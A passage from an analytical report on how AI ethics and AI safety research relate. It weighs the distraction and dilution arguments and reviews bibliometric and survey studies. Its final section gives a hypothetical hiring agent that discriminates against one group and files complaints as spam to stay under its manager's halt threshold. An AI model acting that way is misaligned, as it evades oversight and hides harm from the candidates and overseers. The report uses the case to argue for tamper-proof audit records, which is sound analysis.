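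The evidence on institutions is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the argument premise by premise and finds it "largely unsupported", partly because attention to present harms did not fall, and in some cases grew, as discussion of existential risk increased. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show how much attention present harms would have received without that discussion. If newspapers published 100 articles a year on biased algorithms before the debate about extinction and 150 after it, they might have published 200 without it.

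The best example for Crawford's side is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which dropped its focus on bias in 2025. But the government turned it into an AI Security Institute at the same time, so a change in political priorities may explain the decision better than fear of superintelligence does.

Whether warnings about superintelligence serve companies depends on what the people giving them ask for. A company that sells risk scores loses nothing by promising to be careful with superintelligence in 20 years' time, and may look responsible for doing so. A licensing authority or a ban on development could restrict what companies do, and supporters of the long-term concern have called for both. Critics are right to be suspicious of promises that require nothing of a company now, but they can't assume that every warning serves the companies.

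### The dilution argument

Some people who put extreme risks first also object to a joint agenda. They fear that it would spread too little effort over too many problems. Baum's account of the futurists supplies most of the premises:

1. All lives count equally, including those of future people.
2. There could be far more future people than present ones.
3. Very advanced AI could affect all of them, while a biased risk score probably could not.
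4. A given amount of effort therefore does most good if people spend it on advanced AI.
5. A broad agenda spends some of the effort elsewhere, and so does less good.

Step 4 does not follow from the first three, because it also requires that effort can make a difference. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng thought it could not, and compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is weaker now that researchers have capable agents to study, but Ng was right to ask whether the work could be productive. A futurist has to show both that it can be and that the stakes are high.

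Step 5 assumes that total effort is fixed. Suppose a narrow coalition raises 100 units of money and spends all of it on extreme risk. A broad coalition that spends half its money on extreme risk does better by the futurists' standard if it raises more than 200 units.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that a broader message could attract more support. The researchers, who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about harms closer to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. However, the researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations with a stake in the result, and a person who worries about a job may not support research on agents that resist being switched off. The researchers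 also do not emphasise discrimination among the harms.

The dilution argument also depends on a clear line between extreme risk and everything else, but *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp one. A fault in medical software that harms ten patients in one hospital could be a catastrophe if every hospital used the same software, and the engineer who repairs it does the same work in both cases. This reasoning works well for faults that grow with scale but poorly for Bostrom's treacherous turn, which might have no small-scale version.

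In practice, safety research was already broad. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched for papers in November 2023, found 2,783 candidates and selected 383, most of them peer-reviewed. They sorted these into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as training a classifier when some of the labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including agents that tamper with their rewards or do not cooperate with correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

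Someone who fears dilution could take this as proof that it has already happened, though the result partly reflects the search, which looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align". "Robust" brings in a great deal of ordinary engineering. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The field is broad but does not necessarily cover fairness, since none of the eight types of risk is discrimination.

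### How far apart the research fields are

Research on AI ethics, which includes most work on fairness, and research on AI safety have developed largely separately. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked for papers that connect them. The study collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. It used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score each available paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field, and again on how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. To score 3 on the second scale, a paper had to argue explicitly that the concerns are connected and show how one problem belongs to both, which is close to what this report means by integration.

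| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Brings the concerns together | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | Little | 32 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the papers count as critical bridging. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were more likely to build bridges. Three-quarters of ethics papers never referred to safety research, and 60 per cent of safety papers never referred to ethics research. This fits the uneven exchange that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh proposed, in which the long-term side has more to gain.

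Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement, which has the largest number in the table, as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields. But a paper on noisy labels may ignore algorithmic discrimination simply because it is about something else, so the number may overstate deliberate refusal. The scores are also rough. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figure is not an independent check.

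Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure is 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because each collaboration between the fields counts against both groups but only once in the total.

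This calculation works for a network with exactly two groups, but 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers had written on both subjects. Leaving those authors out or assigning each to one side will make the fields look more separate than their members' interests are.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the links between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This dependence mostly reflects how these researchers collaborate in general, because the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random on the same network. The distances between researchers are better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs from different fields could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent under random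 labels.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents rated biased decisions and human extinction as more serious than the other two risks they were asked about, and researchers from different disciplines largely agreed about severity. Although 77 respondents identified with more than one research area, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least. Several interviewees thought that the fields shared goals and that the obstacle to collaboration was finding the right people and expertise, although one complained that "the safety groups have money and presence".

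That complaint applies the distraction argument to research funding, and one interview is not enough to settle it. The agreement about severity is also less surprising because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so people who think the other field is a waste of time were unlikely to be in the sample. Still, the survey suggests that researchers can take both concerns seriously but work on them separately, for ordinary reasons such as training, time and whom they know.

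### When the deployed product is an agent

Most of these arguments treat deployed products and capable agents as different things, which they were in 2016. COMPAS only produced a score, and nobody could buy an agent of the kind Bostrom described. Companies now sell agents that read files, write to people and operate other software. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety researchers both study such systems, but that ethics researchers look mostly at harm to the people who interact with them, while safety researchers look mostly at what agents do on their own or with other agents.

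A hypothetical case shows how treating the two concerns separately can miss a problem. An employer uses an agent to fill vacancies and rewards it for speed. The agent reads applications, invites candidates to interviews and sorts the complaints inbox. It learns that candidates from one group ask to reschedule interviews more often, so it invites 20 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent of equally qualified candidates from another group. A manager will halt the agent if more than 20 complaints arrive in a month. Thirty arrive, but the agent files 15 as spam, so the manager sees only 15 and does not halt it.

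An agent that screens candidates might both discriminate and avoid being switched off. To measure the discrimination, an auditor would need records that the agent cannot alter, and protecting those records is a problem for control researchers. The manager responsible for halting the agent would need to know that it treats candidates unequally, which is something fairness researchers study. ProPublica's reporters did not have the auditor's problem when they checked COMPAS against arrest records in Broward County, because COMPAS could not edit those records.

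In such a case the distraction argument is much weaker, since money spent on secure records also protects the rejected candidates. The dilution argument is much weaker too. An agent that interferes with its own supervision in a small way gives researchers something to study before a more capable agent does it in a large way. But a log on a separate computer might stop the less capable agent and could fail against one able to break into that computer. Auditors would also have to allow for models that recognise tests, a problem noted in the second International AI Safety Report.

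Many deployed algorithms are still simple scores, and the old arguments apply to them unchanged. A county that spends its whole budget on controlling agents will do nothing for defendants like Paul Zilly. For agents, the shared work is more obvious, but researchers have hardly begun it. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, about a fifth of the disengaged papers but none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness and resistance to deliberate interference. An auditor of the recruitment agent would badly need both.
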